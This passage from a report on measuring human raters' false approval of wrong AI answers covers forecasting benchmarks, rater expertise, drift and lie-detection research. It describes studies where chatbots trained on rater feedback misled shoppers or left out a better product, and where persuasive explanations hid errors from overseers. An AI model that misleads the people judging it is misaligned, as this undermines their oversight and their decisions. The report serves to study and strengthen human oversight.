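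The Brier score also depends on the questions. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. The first predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the even questions, scoring 0.25 on those and about 0.125 on average. The second gives every rare event a 5% chance but scores 0.15 on the even questions, for a lower, and so better, average of about 0.10. A wave with more rare events would therefore tend to give better scores even if the model had not improved.

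Small differences between releases are hard to detect. If two releases each answer a different set of 200 yes/no questions with about 70% accuracy, chance alone could explain any difference under about 9 points. If they answer the same 200 questions, and exactly one release is right on 20% of them, that margin falls to about 6 points. Each release would give only about 60 wrong answers, so a false approval rate near 30% would have to change by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

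### Forecasting benchmarks and their human baselines

Several organizations already run the forecasting part of this procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, runs ForecastBench, which began with a 2024 paper of the same name by Karger, Chen and colleagues. It opens a new round of questions every two weeks. Half of the questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest, such as whether protests in a country will increase by a given date, come from templates applied to databases.

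The human baseline consists of superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, they clearly beat the best language models, which did about as well as the median member of the public. By October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

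Failing to find a difference does not prove equality, and the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving systems with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute lists the same limitation and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

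It is also unclear how much of the score reflects the systems' own forecasting, because participants see the market price from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than repeating that price. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9.

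A rater study would face the same problem, because raters who know the price may approve any forecast close to it. The developer should either show raters the price in every wave or not show it in any.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from July 2024. The score fell because it depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had increased. A developer who copied the published scores at each release would therefore record a decline in performance that had not occurred. Rescoring all the stored forecasts together avoids this error.

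Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores a forecast by its distance from the latest crowd forecast. That is a reasonable provisional estimate of correctness, but using it to measure the gap would compare human approval with another human judgment, so only resolved questions should count.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, which also takes its questions from live prediction markets. Prophet Arena gives every model the same background information, so differences in their scores are easier to attribute to the models than to their search tools. It asks for new forecasts as the event approaches. The paper's dataset covers 1,367 resolved events.

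FutureX instead tests agents that do their own searching. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), FutureX runs weekly and has questions at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are multiple-choice with few options and count for 10% of the overall score. The hardest are open-ended questions about quantities that change quickly, and they count for 40%. These formats call for a definite answer, so raters can approve or reject it directly, although luck still affects the result.

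Competitions give more recent comparisons with people. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and it projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had cautioned in August that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

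The leaders are mostly specialized systems that combine several models with their own search pipelines, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that any single model has improved. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. To compare releases, a developer needs a fixed set-up like the one used for FutureEval's model leaderboard, which gives every major model the same prompt.

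These benchmarks all measure forecast accuracy, so the developer would have to collect the raters' verdicts separately. Some questions would be unsuitable. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings. A model can answer such questions largely from past frequencies, which leaves little room for a persuasive but wrong explanation.

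### Leakage and correlated outcomes

Researchers who can't wait for new outcomes often use backtesting, which means asking a model about events that happened after its training data ended. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak into these tests.

Search engines can leak later information even when researchers restrict a search to pages from before a certain date, because websites update old pages without changing the date. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. The ranking of results can also leak information. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles on American electoral politics, probably because the search engine had learned the association from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Deleting pages that mention later events would not fix this,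 since the articles may predate 2020.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If that question appears in a 2025 backtest, a model given that date can rule out "yes", because the backtest includes only resolved questions and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for similar reasons.

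Questions written from news reports have a related bias, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would think to ask that before it happened, so the question suggests the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the dataset's four-option questions without giving it any articles, and it reached up to 80% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

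Live questions avoid most of this, but a developer can reintroduce the bias by scoring a wave too early. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve early as "yes" but usually not as "no", so an interim score would favour a model that tends to say "yes". The developer should score each question only after its closing date, even if the answer is known sooner.

Questions that resolve after a model's release can still have correlated outcomes. One election can decide dozens of political and economic questions, so 200 questions may provide much less information than 200 independent ones. If they fall into 20 groups of ten, and a fifth of the variation lies between groups, the earlier margin of error of 9 points grows to about 15.

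When the outcomes of questions are correlated, scoring can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that gives every event in a set either a two-thirds or a one-third chance. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and an honest one says 50%. In a large set, one of the gamblers will almost certainly score best and the honest forecaster will come second. Picking the best of many releases on a single set of questions therefore tends to select a lucky gambler. If raters also find confident forecasts more convincing, such a release could have a small gap in one period and a large one in the next, with no change in the model. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each.

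### How long to wait

Outcomes may arrive too late to influence the release that the developer is testing. ForecastBench publishes preliminary rankings once at least 225 of a system's database questions have resolved, typically about ten days after submission, but a system takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard. A company that releases a model every two months would get its main leaderboard results shortly before the next release. Even after 50 days, according to Dominus's account of the institute's analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions keep that position.

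Questions that resolve sooner give results faster, but they change what the test measures. Paleka and colleagues warn that models that do well on short-range forecasts may not do well on longer ones. Raters may also find a claim about next week easier to check than one about next year, which would lower false approval for reasons unrelated to the model.

Replaying past events gives immediate feedback. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that such tests typically rely on stored web pages or simulations, so agents can't use the live web as they would in practice. A developer could use these tests for early warning and the live series for the official record. Raters can give their verdicts within days of a release, so only the correctness scores have to wait for the questions to resolve. If the developer starts a new wave of questions at each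 release, without waiting for the last one to resolve, the series will cover every release, with results arriving a few weeks or months later.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

An experiment can shorten the wait by using outcomes the researchers already know. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind *Machine Bullshit*, compared feedback given before and after a shopper learns the consequences of a chatbot's advice. As in the shopping test described earlier, only the chatbot can see which products have the feature the shopper needs.

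Llama-3.1-70B provided the training feedback by playing the shopper, talking to two chatbots and choosing the more satisfactory one. In the "immediate" condition, it chose straight after the conversations. In the "hindsight" condition, it first learned whether the product it had bought had the feature. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on each kind of feedback.

The researchers recruited 200 participants through the website Prolific and divided them among ten shopping scenarios, with half using each version. Participants asked for information, received pre-written replies from the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

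| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price relative to the cheapest suitable one. The regret rate was based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

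Before the outcome was known, the two versions had nearly identical ratings. They differed by 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.28, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either version. These ratings measure satisfaction, but approval ratings can mislead a developer in the same way.

The study can't show how much each kind of training contributed, because no participants used the chatbot as it was before training. In the simulated tests, immediate feedback lowered the value of decisions as training went on, while hindsight feedback raised it. But these tests depend on how well the model imitates a shopper. In a separate check, the model's choice of store matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

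Hindsight did not remove every incentive to mislead. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although its table listed another with adjustable racks for $770. The simulated shopper in training learned only about the product it had bought, so it couldn't penalize the chatbot for leaving out a better one.

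Second ratings, given after the outcome is known, would be less reliable in a forecasting study. In the shop, the chatbot had the facts, so a claim that proved false was already a bad answer when the chatbot made it. But a sound 70% forecast turns out wrong three times in ten, and raters who have just seen it fail may mark it down anyway. A developer should therefore use the outcomes to score the original verdicts and treat second ratings as a separate measure of how people react to results.

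## Choosing raters and holding their expertise fixed

A change in the raters can look like a change in the model. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors check the same 70 ChatGPT answers to questions about medicines, nearly all asked by physicians. The doctors did not know which answers came from ChatGPT and which came from human colleagues. A resident with one year of experience reported factual errors in 45.7% of the ChatGPT answers, a resident with four years in 32.9%, and a specialist with 23 years in 55.7%. If a developer had used the four-year resident for one release and the specialist for the next, the share of answers with reported errors would have risen by about 23 percentage points, even though the answers were identical.

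The study had only one doctor at each level, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of personal strictness. A developer has to control for both, because a new panel (the people who rate in a given wave) can differ from the old one in training or strictness.

The mix of raters also affects the approval rate. Suppose non-experts approve 60% of wrong answers and specialists approve 20%. A panel with equal numbers of each approves 40%. If the next panel has three non-experts for every specialist, it approves 50%, even though the model and each group's approval rate have stayed the same.

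### Conditions to fix or record

The developer should keep these conditions the same in every wave, or at least record when they change:

- Subject knowledge, preferably as measured by a test.
- The time limit for each answer.
- Tools, such as web search or a way to run code.
- Pay, including any bonus for correct verdicts.
- Instructions, including the definition of "correct" and any warning that answers may be wrong.
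- Blinding, meaning whether raters know or can guess which model wrote an answer.
- Whether raters consult an AI system themselves, and which version.

Time limits can greatly reduce raters' accuracy. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer four-option questions about stories that take 15–30 minutes to read. Even the combined vote of four people was right only 50% of the time. An earlier team without a time limit had reached about 94% on the same dataset.

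However, more time does not make up for missing knowledge. GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions described earlier, was also tested on skilled people from other fields. They got 34% of the questions right, compared with 65% for experts and 25% expected from guessing, even though they spent over half an hour on a typical question and could search the web. But these figures measure how well people answer questions, and someone who can't answer a question may still spot a mistake in a model's answer.

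Pay and instructions vary widely between studies. Wen and colleagues paid raters on the reading task $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Bowman and colleagues paid participants at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes an experiment in which business users were warned to distrust the AI and paid accordingly. Raters who expect mistakes probably approve fewer answers, correct or not, so adding such a warning between two releases could make the newer model look less convincing than it is.

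Blinding matters even for specialists. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians' ratings of answers by doctors and by GPT-3, an early language model. Six physicians who did not know the source rated both about equally for accuracy, while three who did know rated the AI answers significantly lower. The researchers attribute the difference to bias against AI, which is plausible, but the two groups were different people, which could also explain some of it.

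Raters may recognize a model even when its name is removed. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), programmers saw pairs of identically formatted answers, one from ChatGPT and one from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time, from its formal language, structure, length and odd errors. Telling two releases of one model apart is probably harder, but raters who use the model every day may manage it. A developer can check by asking raters to guess the release after they have given their verdicts.

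### Raters who consult an AI

Bowman and colleagues tested how well people do when they work with a model on questions that neither can reliably answer alone. They used the timed story questions and MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Participants could ask a 52-billion-parameter chatbot anything, and restart the conversation if they suspected an answer was made up. They then chose an answer and stated their confidence.

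| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate for experts, without the five-minute limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. This is encouraging for human oversight of AI, but it complicates comparisons between waves. If a panel began using such an assistant between two releases, its accuracy could rise by 18 to 28 points, which would make the newer model's mistakes seem easier to catch.

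The participants' average confidence on the exam questions also rose, from 54% to 80%, and not always with good reason. Their combined vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions where it reached the highest confidence level. Some participants had accepted plausible false claims from the chatbot that they couldn't check. These figures come from four people per task, and they don't give a false approval rate because the participants were choosing an answer.

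*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a later experiment that found the same mixture of benefit and risk. Access to a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they resisted only 35% of wrong recommendations that had a supporting citation, compared with 92% of those that had none. Whether a citation supported the answer was judged by physicians rather than assigned at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, a release that starts adding citations might raise false approval among trained professionals.

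An AI that raters consult can also be lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave higher scores than the human examiners. It broadly agreed with them on style and language but overlooked many legal and logical weaknesses they had noted. Raters who relied on its opinion would therefore approve more poor answers.

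The simplest rule is to forbid outside AI help and watch for signs of it, as Wen and colleagues did. A developer who wants to study AI-assisted review can instead give every rater the same saved version of one assistant in every wave. Otherwise the raters' assistant will improve along with the model they are judging.

### Rating stored answers again

Some changes are beyond a developer's control. Raters leave, grow tired, learn the task or read more AI-written text in daily life, and their verdicts shift even when the written procedure stays the same. This is rater drift. The main control for it is to include stored answers from earlier releases in every wave:

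1. At each release, the developer stores a sample of right and wrong answers exactly as the model gave them.
2. In the next wave, the developer removes anything that identifies the release and shuffles the stored answers among the new ones.
3. The same raters judge both, without knowing that some are old. No rater sees the same question twice.

Suppose raters approved 30% of the first release's wrong answers when it came out. In the second wave, the new panel approves 36% of those same answers and 45% of the second release's wrong answers. Of the apparent 15-point rise in false approval between releases, six points come from the change of panel and nine from the new answers.

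Subtracting 36% from 45% gives the same nine points without using the first wave. The developer needs the original 30% only to measure drift and to connect the waves into a longer series.

This subtraction is valid if the change in the panel affects old and new answers by the same number of points. It may not, because raters who have used the first release for months may have become better at catching its mistakes but not the second release's. If they now approve only 24% of the stored mistakes and still approve 45% of the new ones, the subtraction gives 21 points, although the original panel would have seen 15. Stored answers can also go out of date, for instance when a question concerns the current version of a software library.

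An equal shift in points is also implausible near 0% or 100%. One can instead assume an equal shift in log-odds, as in the earlier adjustment for replaced questions. The choice hardly matters in the example, where removing the drift lowers the new model's 45% to 38% using log-odds and to 39% using points. But if the new panel approved 90% of the new mistakes, subtracting six points would give 84%, while the log-odds method would give 87%.

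The developer can test the assumption by storing answers from several releases and having each wave of raters score them. If approval of the first release's mistakes rises by six points and approval of the second's falls by four, no single correction can be right for the third release. Keeping some raters from the previous wave also helps the developer see whether the shift comes from new raters or from changes in the returning ones.

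Re-rating adds noise as well as information. With 350 independent verdicts on wrong answers in each group, the six-point drift has a margin of error of about seven points, so it could be chance. The nine-point difference within the second wave would just exceed its margin, which is similar. A developer should therefore always compare old and new answers within the same wave, not only when the drift is statistically significant.

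Developers can avoid one source of drift in raters' expertise by withholding feedback. Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them how to use the chatbot better. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. This suggests little learning within a single session of 100 questions, but raters who serve in many waves would have much longer to learn.

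### Sorting raters by tested skill

An overall false approval rate can hide a change that affects only some raters. The developer can see such changes by dividing the panel into skill groups (strata) and reporting each group's rate separately. Three groups are enough for most purposes: non-experts, trained raters who know the basics of the subject, and specialists.

Job titles are a poor way to assign people to these groups. In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, the resident with more experience reported fewer errors than the beginner. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task through the same company, and one person in each group far outperformed the rest without the model's help (84% against an average of 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). The researchers excluded both from the results because the experiment required participants who knew less than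 the model, and they acknowledge that this creates a selection effect. Setting the limits for each group before the wave begins avoids having to remove people afterwards.

A screening test should resemble the rating work. Candidates judge model answers in the relevant subject, half of them wrong, under the wave's time limit. These answers must not appear in the wave. The test is scored by d′, which measures how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, so a candidate can't score well by approving or rejecting everything.

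Short tests misclassify many people. A candidate who judges 65% of answers correctly has a 26% chance of getting at least eight out of ten, but only a 3% chance of getting at least 32 out of 40. The test must also stay equally difficult over the years, or the meaning of "specialist" will change. A developer can replace its questions gradually, with the same overlap as in the main answer set.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much false approval rose after the first release, once the drift measured on stored answers is subtracted. Each cell gives the rise from the first release to the second, then from the first to the third, in points.

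| Pattern | Non-experts | Trained raters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-experts diverge | +12, +20 | +1, +2 | 0, +1 |
| The divergence reaches specialists | +12, +20 | +3, +14 | 0, +10 |
| All groups diverge together | +10, +11 | +11, +10 | +9, +10 |

If approval diverges from verified correctness only among non-experts, the newer models probably no longer have the faults that anyone can see, such as contradictions and clumsy wording, but still make mistakes that take subject knowledge to notice. Non-expert approval then becomes a worse guide to correctness, while specialist review still works.

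When specialists' approval also diverges from verified correctness, their subject knowledge is no longer enough to find the mistakes in the time allowed. The wording may have become more persuasive, or the model may have stopped making the errors that specialists know to look for. Giving specialists several hours to check a sample of the answers would show whether they lacked the knowledge to find the mistakes or only the time.

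A similar jump in the gap for every group at the same release suggests a cause that has little to do with expertise. The answer key may mark some of the new model's correct answers wrong, or the mix of questions may have changed. A new feature of the answers, such as citations, might also persuade all groups about equally. The developer should recheck the key first, because an error there would make the rest of the analysis pointless.

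Comparisons between rater groups can mislead when one group already approves nearly everything. If non-experts approve 90% of wrong answers at the first release, their rate can rise by at most ten percentage points, so a later rise among specialists may appear to be limited to them.

These interpretations still need testing on a series of releases. Wen and colleagues recruited only one kind of rater for each task, so their experiment can't show whether raters with more expertise would have been misled less.

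### Experts and lay people judging the same answers

Several studies have compared groups of raters at a single point in time. Shekar and colleagues provide the clearest numbers for lay people. They had four physicians rate GPT-3's answers to 150 medical questions from a website where doctors answer the public, and sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public judged a selection of these answers, along with answers from doctors, without knowing the source. These raters called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

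By the earlier formula, the public's d′ for telling high-accuracy from low-accuracy answers was only about 0.5, with a strong lean towards approval. But the 87% false approval rate may include some answers that were acceptable. An answer could count as low-accuracy because most of the physicians had marked it "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and the blinding comparison suggests that this may have made them stricter.

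Lay people also seem to notice less difference between newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models favourably and almost equally. A lay panel might therefore miss a similar difference between two releases of one model.

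However, physicians rated medical accuracy, while lay people rated trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice. Their ratings could differ for that reason alone. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, has a better design for this purpose. It gave lay raters a simplified version of the experts' scoring guide. It then calculated how many of the behaviours confirmed by two experts the lay raters detected, and how often the lay raters correctly reported that a behaviour was absent.

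Specialists are not always stricter. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, inflammatory bowel disease specialists and other clinicians rated human and ChatGPT-4 answers about the disease. The specialists gave higher average scores for accuracy (4.44 out of 5, against the other clinicians' 3.96) and for the three other qualities they rated. If most of the answers were right, the specialists may have recognized good advice more readily, but average scores alone can't show whether that is the reason.

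In programming, even people with relevant skills miss many errors. Kabir and colleagues gave 12 programmers, mostly students, 20 minutes to work through up to eight Stack Overflow questions. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but could not look up the questions on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time.

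Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had convinced them, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with the topic and missing an error. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because participants rated their own familiarity and the study collected only 56 pairs of ratings. If five-eighths of those pairs involved a wrong ChatGPT answer, the 39% has a margin of error of about 16 points, and any comparison between levels of expertise would be even less precise.

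A larger and more recent experiment had a similar result. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If every verdict was yes or no, the false approval rate was 51% and d′ was about 0.6. Knowing how to program evidently wasn't enough to make someone a specialist in this task.

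Different panels and question sets can produce opposite results. Kabir and colleagues' participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), 30 developers made the same kind of blind comparison and preferred ChatGPT in 203 of 300 ratings, or 68%. The questions were different, and ChatGPT answered most of Kabir's incorrectly, so the contrast is weak evidence about the developers themselves. But anyone who treated the two studies as consecutive waves would see preference for ChatGPT roughly double or halve, depending on the order.

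Evidence from law is thinner. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers when they did not know the source. The model's text was more complex, and the paper suggests that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. But willingness to act is not a judgment of correctness, and it may have been reasonable if the model's advice was good.

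### Disagreement, cost and the supply of specialists

Specialists often disagree. For *LEXam* (2025), a set of questions from 340 law exams, three legal experts scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and an average error of 1.95 points. Many answers near a pass mark would therefore pass with one expert and fail with another.

Combining verdicts reduces this noise but changes the measurement. If each specialist independently approves 30% of wrong answers, a majority of three approves only about 22%. A developer who switches from single specialists to majority votes would see false approval fall by about eight points even if the model and the specialists stayed the same. Storing every individual verdict is safer because anyone can then recalculate old results under a new rule.

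Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 person-hours labelling 517 ChatGPT answers for errors, or 25 minutes per answer. If each skill group judges 350 wrong answers from the new release, 350 stored wrong answers and 700 right ones, at ten minutes each, a full wave takes about 233 hours per group. That would cost roughly $4,700 at $20 an hour, or $35,000 for specialists at an assumed $150 an hour. Having specialists judge only 100 wrong answers from each release would save most of that money, but with approval rates around 30–40%, the margin of error on the difference between releases would grow to about 13 percentage points.

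A developer could use language models in place of human experts, but would have to keep the model versions fixed too. In the LEXam test, three experts scored 50 answers. A panel of models came closer to the average of two experts' scores than the third expert did on 34 to 37 of the answers, depending on which expert was the third. This agreement doesn't show that the models would catch mistakes the experts miss.

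Money can't solve the problem once few people can judge the answers. Bowman and colleagues' "sandwiching" method requires a model that knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts who check the result. When a model overtakes the experts, nobody is left to do that checking. This will happen first in the subjects where models are strongest, and specialists there may be no better at spotting the remaining errors than non-experts were a few releases earlier.

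A small pool also weakens the other controls. The same five mathematicians may have to judge every wave, so they will start to recognize stored answers, and they may have written some of the questions. Lowering the standard for "specialist" would keep the group large enough, but false approval would rise because the raters knew less. The developer should keep the standard fixed, report how many people still meet it, and end that part of the series when too few do. A proof checker or test suite may still show which answers are wrong, but nobody can measure how often specialists would have caught the mistakes.

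## How well people detect false statements

The programmers who judged assertions in the last section approved about half of the incorrect ones. Whether that is unusually bad depends on how well people detect falsehoods in general. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who study lie detection, and they usually cite an accuracy of 54%. Detecting lies is a different skill from rating AI answers, so this figure is not a good baseline for raters.

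### Judging strangers' lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people judged 16 statements, each from a different stranger and just under a minute long. Usually half of the statements were lies. The judges had no training and no aids such as a polygraph.

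On average, people judging whether statements were truths or lies were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If we count believing a statement as approving it, their false approval rate was 53% and their false rejection rate was 39%. Their average d′, a measure of how well they distinguished truths from lies, was only 0.24.

Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60% accuracy. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, so the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were.

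In 19 studies where professionals and laypeople judged the same statements, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were no more accurate than laypeople. The difference in accuracy was −0.025 standard deviations, slightly in the laypeople's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.105 to 0.055. Across the whole literature, professionals averaged 54.5% and laypeople 53.3%, but most of that gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Professionals were also more sceptical, believing 52% of statements compared with 56% for laypeople.

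Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, attribute the low accuracy mainly to weak behavioural signs of lying, so the judges may not be at fault. If liars and honest people behave almost identically, experience of watching them can't help much.

### Truth bias and the share of true statements

People in these experiments called about 57% of statements true. Psychologists use the term truth bias for this tendency to believe a message whether or not it is honest. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the bias is stronger in daily life, because an experiment forces people to consider whether each statement is a lie, while in conversation they accept much of what they hear without questioning it.

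Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built truth-default theory on this observation. The theory, which he summarizes in *Deception and Deception Detection*, holds that people presume others are honest unless something leads them to stop. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually right, since most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie.

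Levine also thinks accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are very bad liars who give themselves away, while most lie well enough that judges can only guess. If half the statements are lies, one lie in six is obvious, and people guess at random on everything else, they would be right 54% of the time. Similarly, people rating AI answers may get most of their accuracy from catching a minority of glaring mistakes. A release that eliminates those mistakes would then leave raters close to guessing on the rest.

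Because people judge truths more accurately than lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true. The Park–Levine model expresses this as

accuracy = pT + (1 − p)L

where p is the share of statements that are true, T is accuracy on truths and L is accuracy on lies. This is the earlier formula for the raters' error rate in another form, with T = 1 − m and L = 1 − f. For Bond and DePaulo's judges, T is 61% and L is 47%:

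- With 50% true statements, accuracy is 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%.
- With 90% true statements, accuracy is 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%, or about 60%.

The judges have not improved between the two lines. They meet more of the statements that they are better at judging.

The effect is larger for raters who are more inclined to approve. The table compares the lie judges with two hypothetical raters. The indifferent rater approves 80% of answers at random, and the careful rater correctly judges 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones.

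| Judge | False approval | Accuracy when 50% are true | Accuracy when 90% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lie judge | 53% | 54% | 60% |
| Indifferent rater | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Careful rater | 30% | 70% | 70% |

When 90% of answers are right, the rater who ignores the answers scores higher than the careful one. A developer who hired raters by their percentage of correct verdicts on a good model's output would choose the wrong person.

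In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. They varied the share of honest statements, and accuracy rose linearly with that share for people taking part in the conversation and for people watching.

The line should be straight if T and L stay fixed as p changes, but researchers disagree about how fixed people's judgments are. Interpersonal deception theory holds that people are sensitive to whether a speaker is truthful and that interaction changes the effect. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* describes this disagreement from the Park–Levine side. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with another rival, in which people weigh whatever information they have, somewhat like a Bayesian reasoner.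 These two theories make many of the same predictions. For raters of AI answers, the Bayesian-like account would matter most over a long series. People who learn that a model is usually right might reasonably approve a larger share of its answers, so false approval would rise with correctness even if the wrong answers were no more convincing.

### Whether lie detection is a fair comparison

In most lie-detection experiments, people judge a stranger's demeanor and seldom have any facts to check the statement against. Bond and DePaulo also excluded studies that gave the judges systematic aids. People who rate AI answers judge the content instead, and they can often open the source passage, run the program or search the web.

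Of the conditions tested, reading a transcript of what someone said is the closest to reading an AI answer. People who had only a transcript told truths from lies better than people who watched silent video, and about as well as people who could hear the speaker. But when a stranger describes their own opinions or experiences, a transcript gives the reader almost nothing to check.

A wrong answer also isn't always a lie. Levine (2014) defines a lie as an outright falsehood that the speaker knows is false, and notes that honest communication can be inaccurate. By this definition, a model that gets a date wrong because of an error in its training text has not lied. A person looking for signs of dishonesty could correctly find none and still approve a false statement. But mistakes can leave traces that a prepared lie would not, such as a contradiction or a calculation that doesn't add up.

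The result for professionals is particularly hard to apply to specialists who rate AI answers. Police officers have experience with behaviour that barely differs between liars and honest people, whereas a physician's training covers the facts that make a medical answer right or wrong, so it could help a great deal. The mixed results for experts in the last section are better evidence about specialist raters than anything in Bond and DePaulo.

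Truth bias seems more likely than the 54% accuracy figure to carry over to judgments of model answers. It does not depend on seeing a face. Levine reports that some people come across as honest whether or not they are, and an even, fluent style may have the same effect for a model. A model that sounds equally confident when right and when wrong would gain approval for its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

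### What evidence and context add

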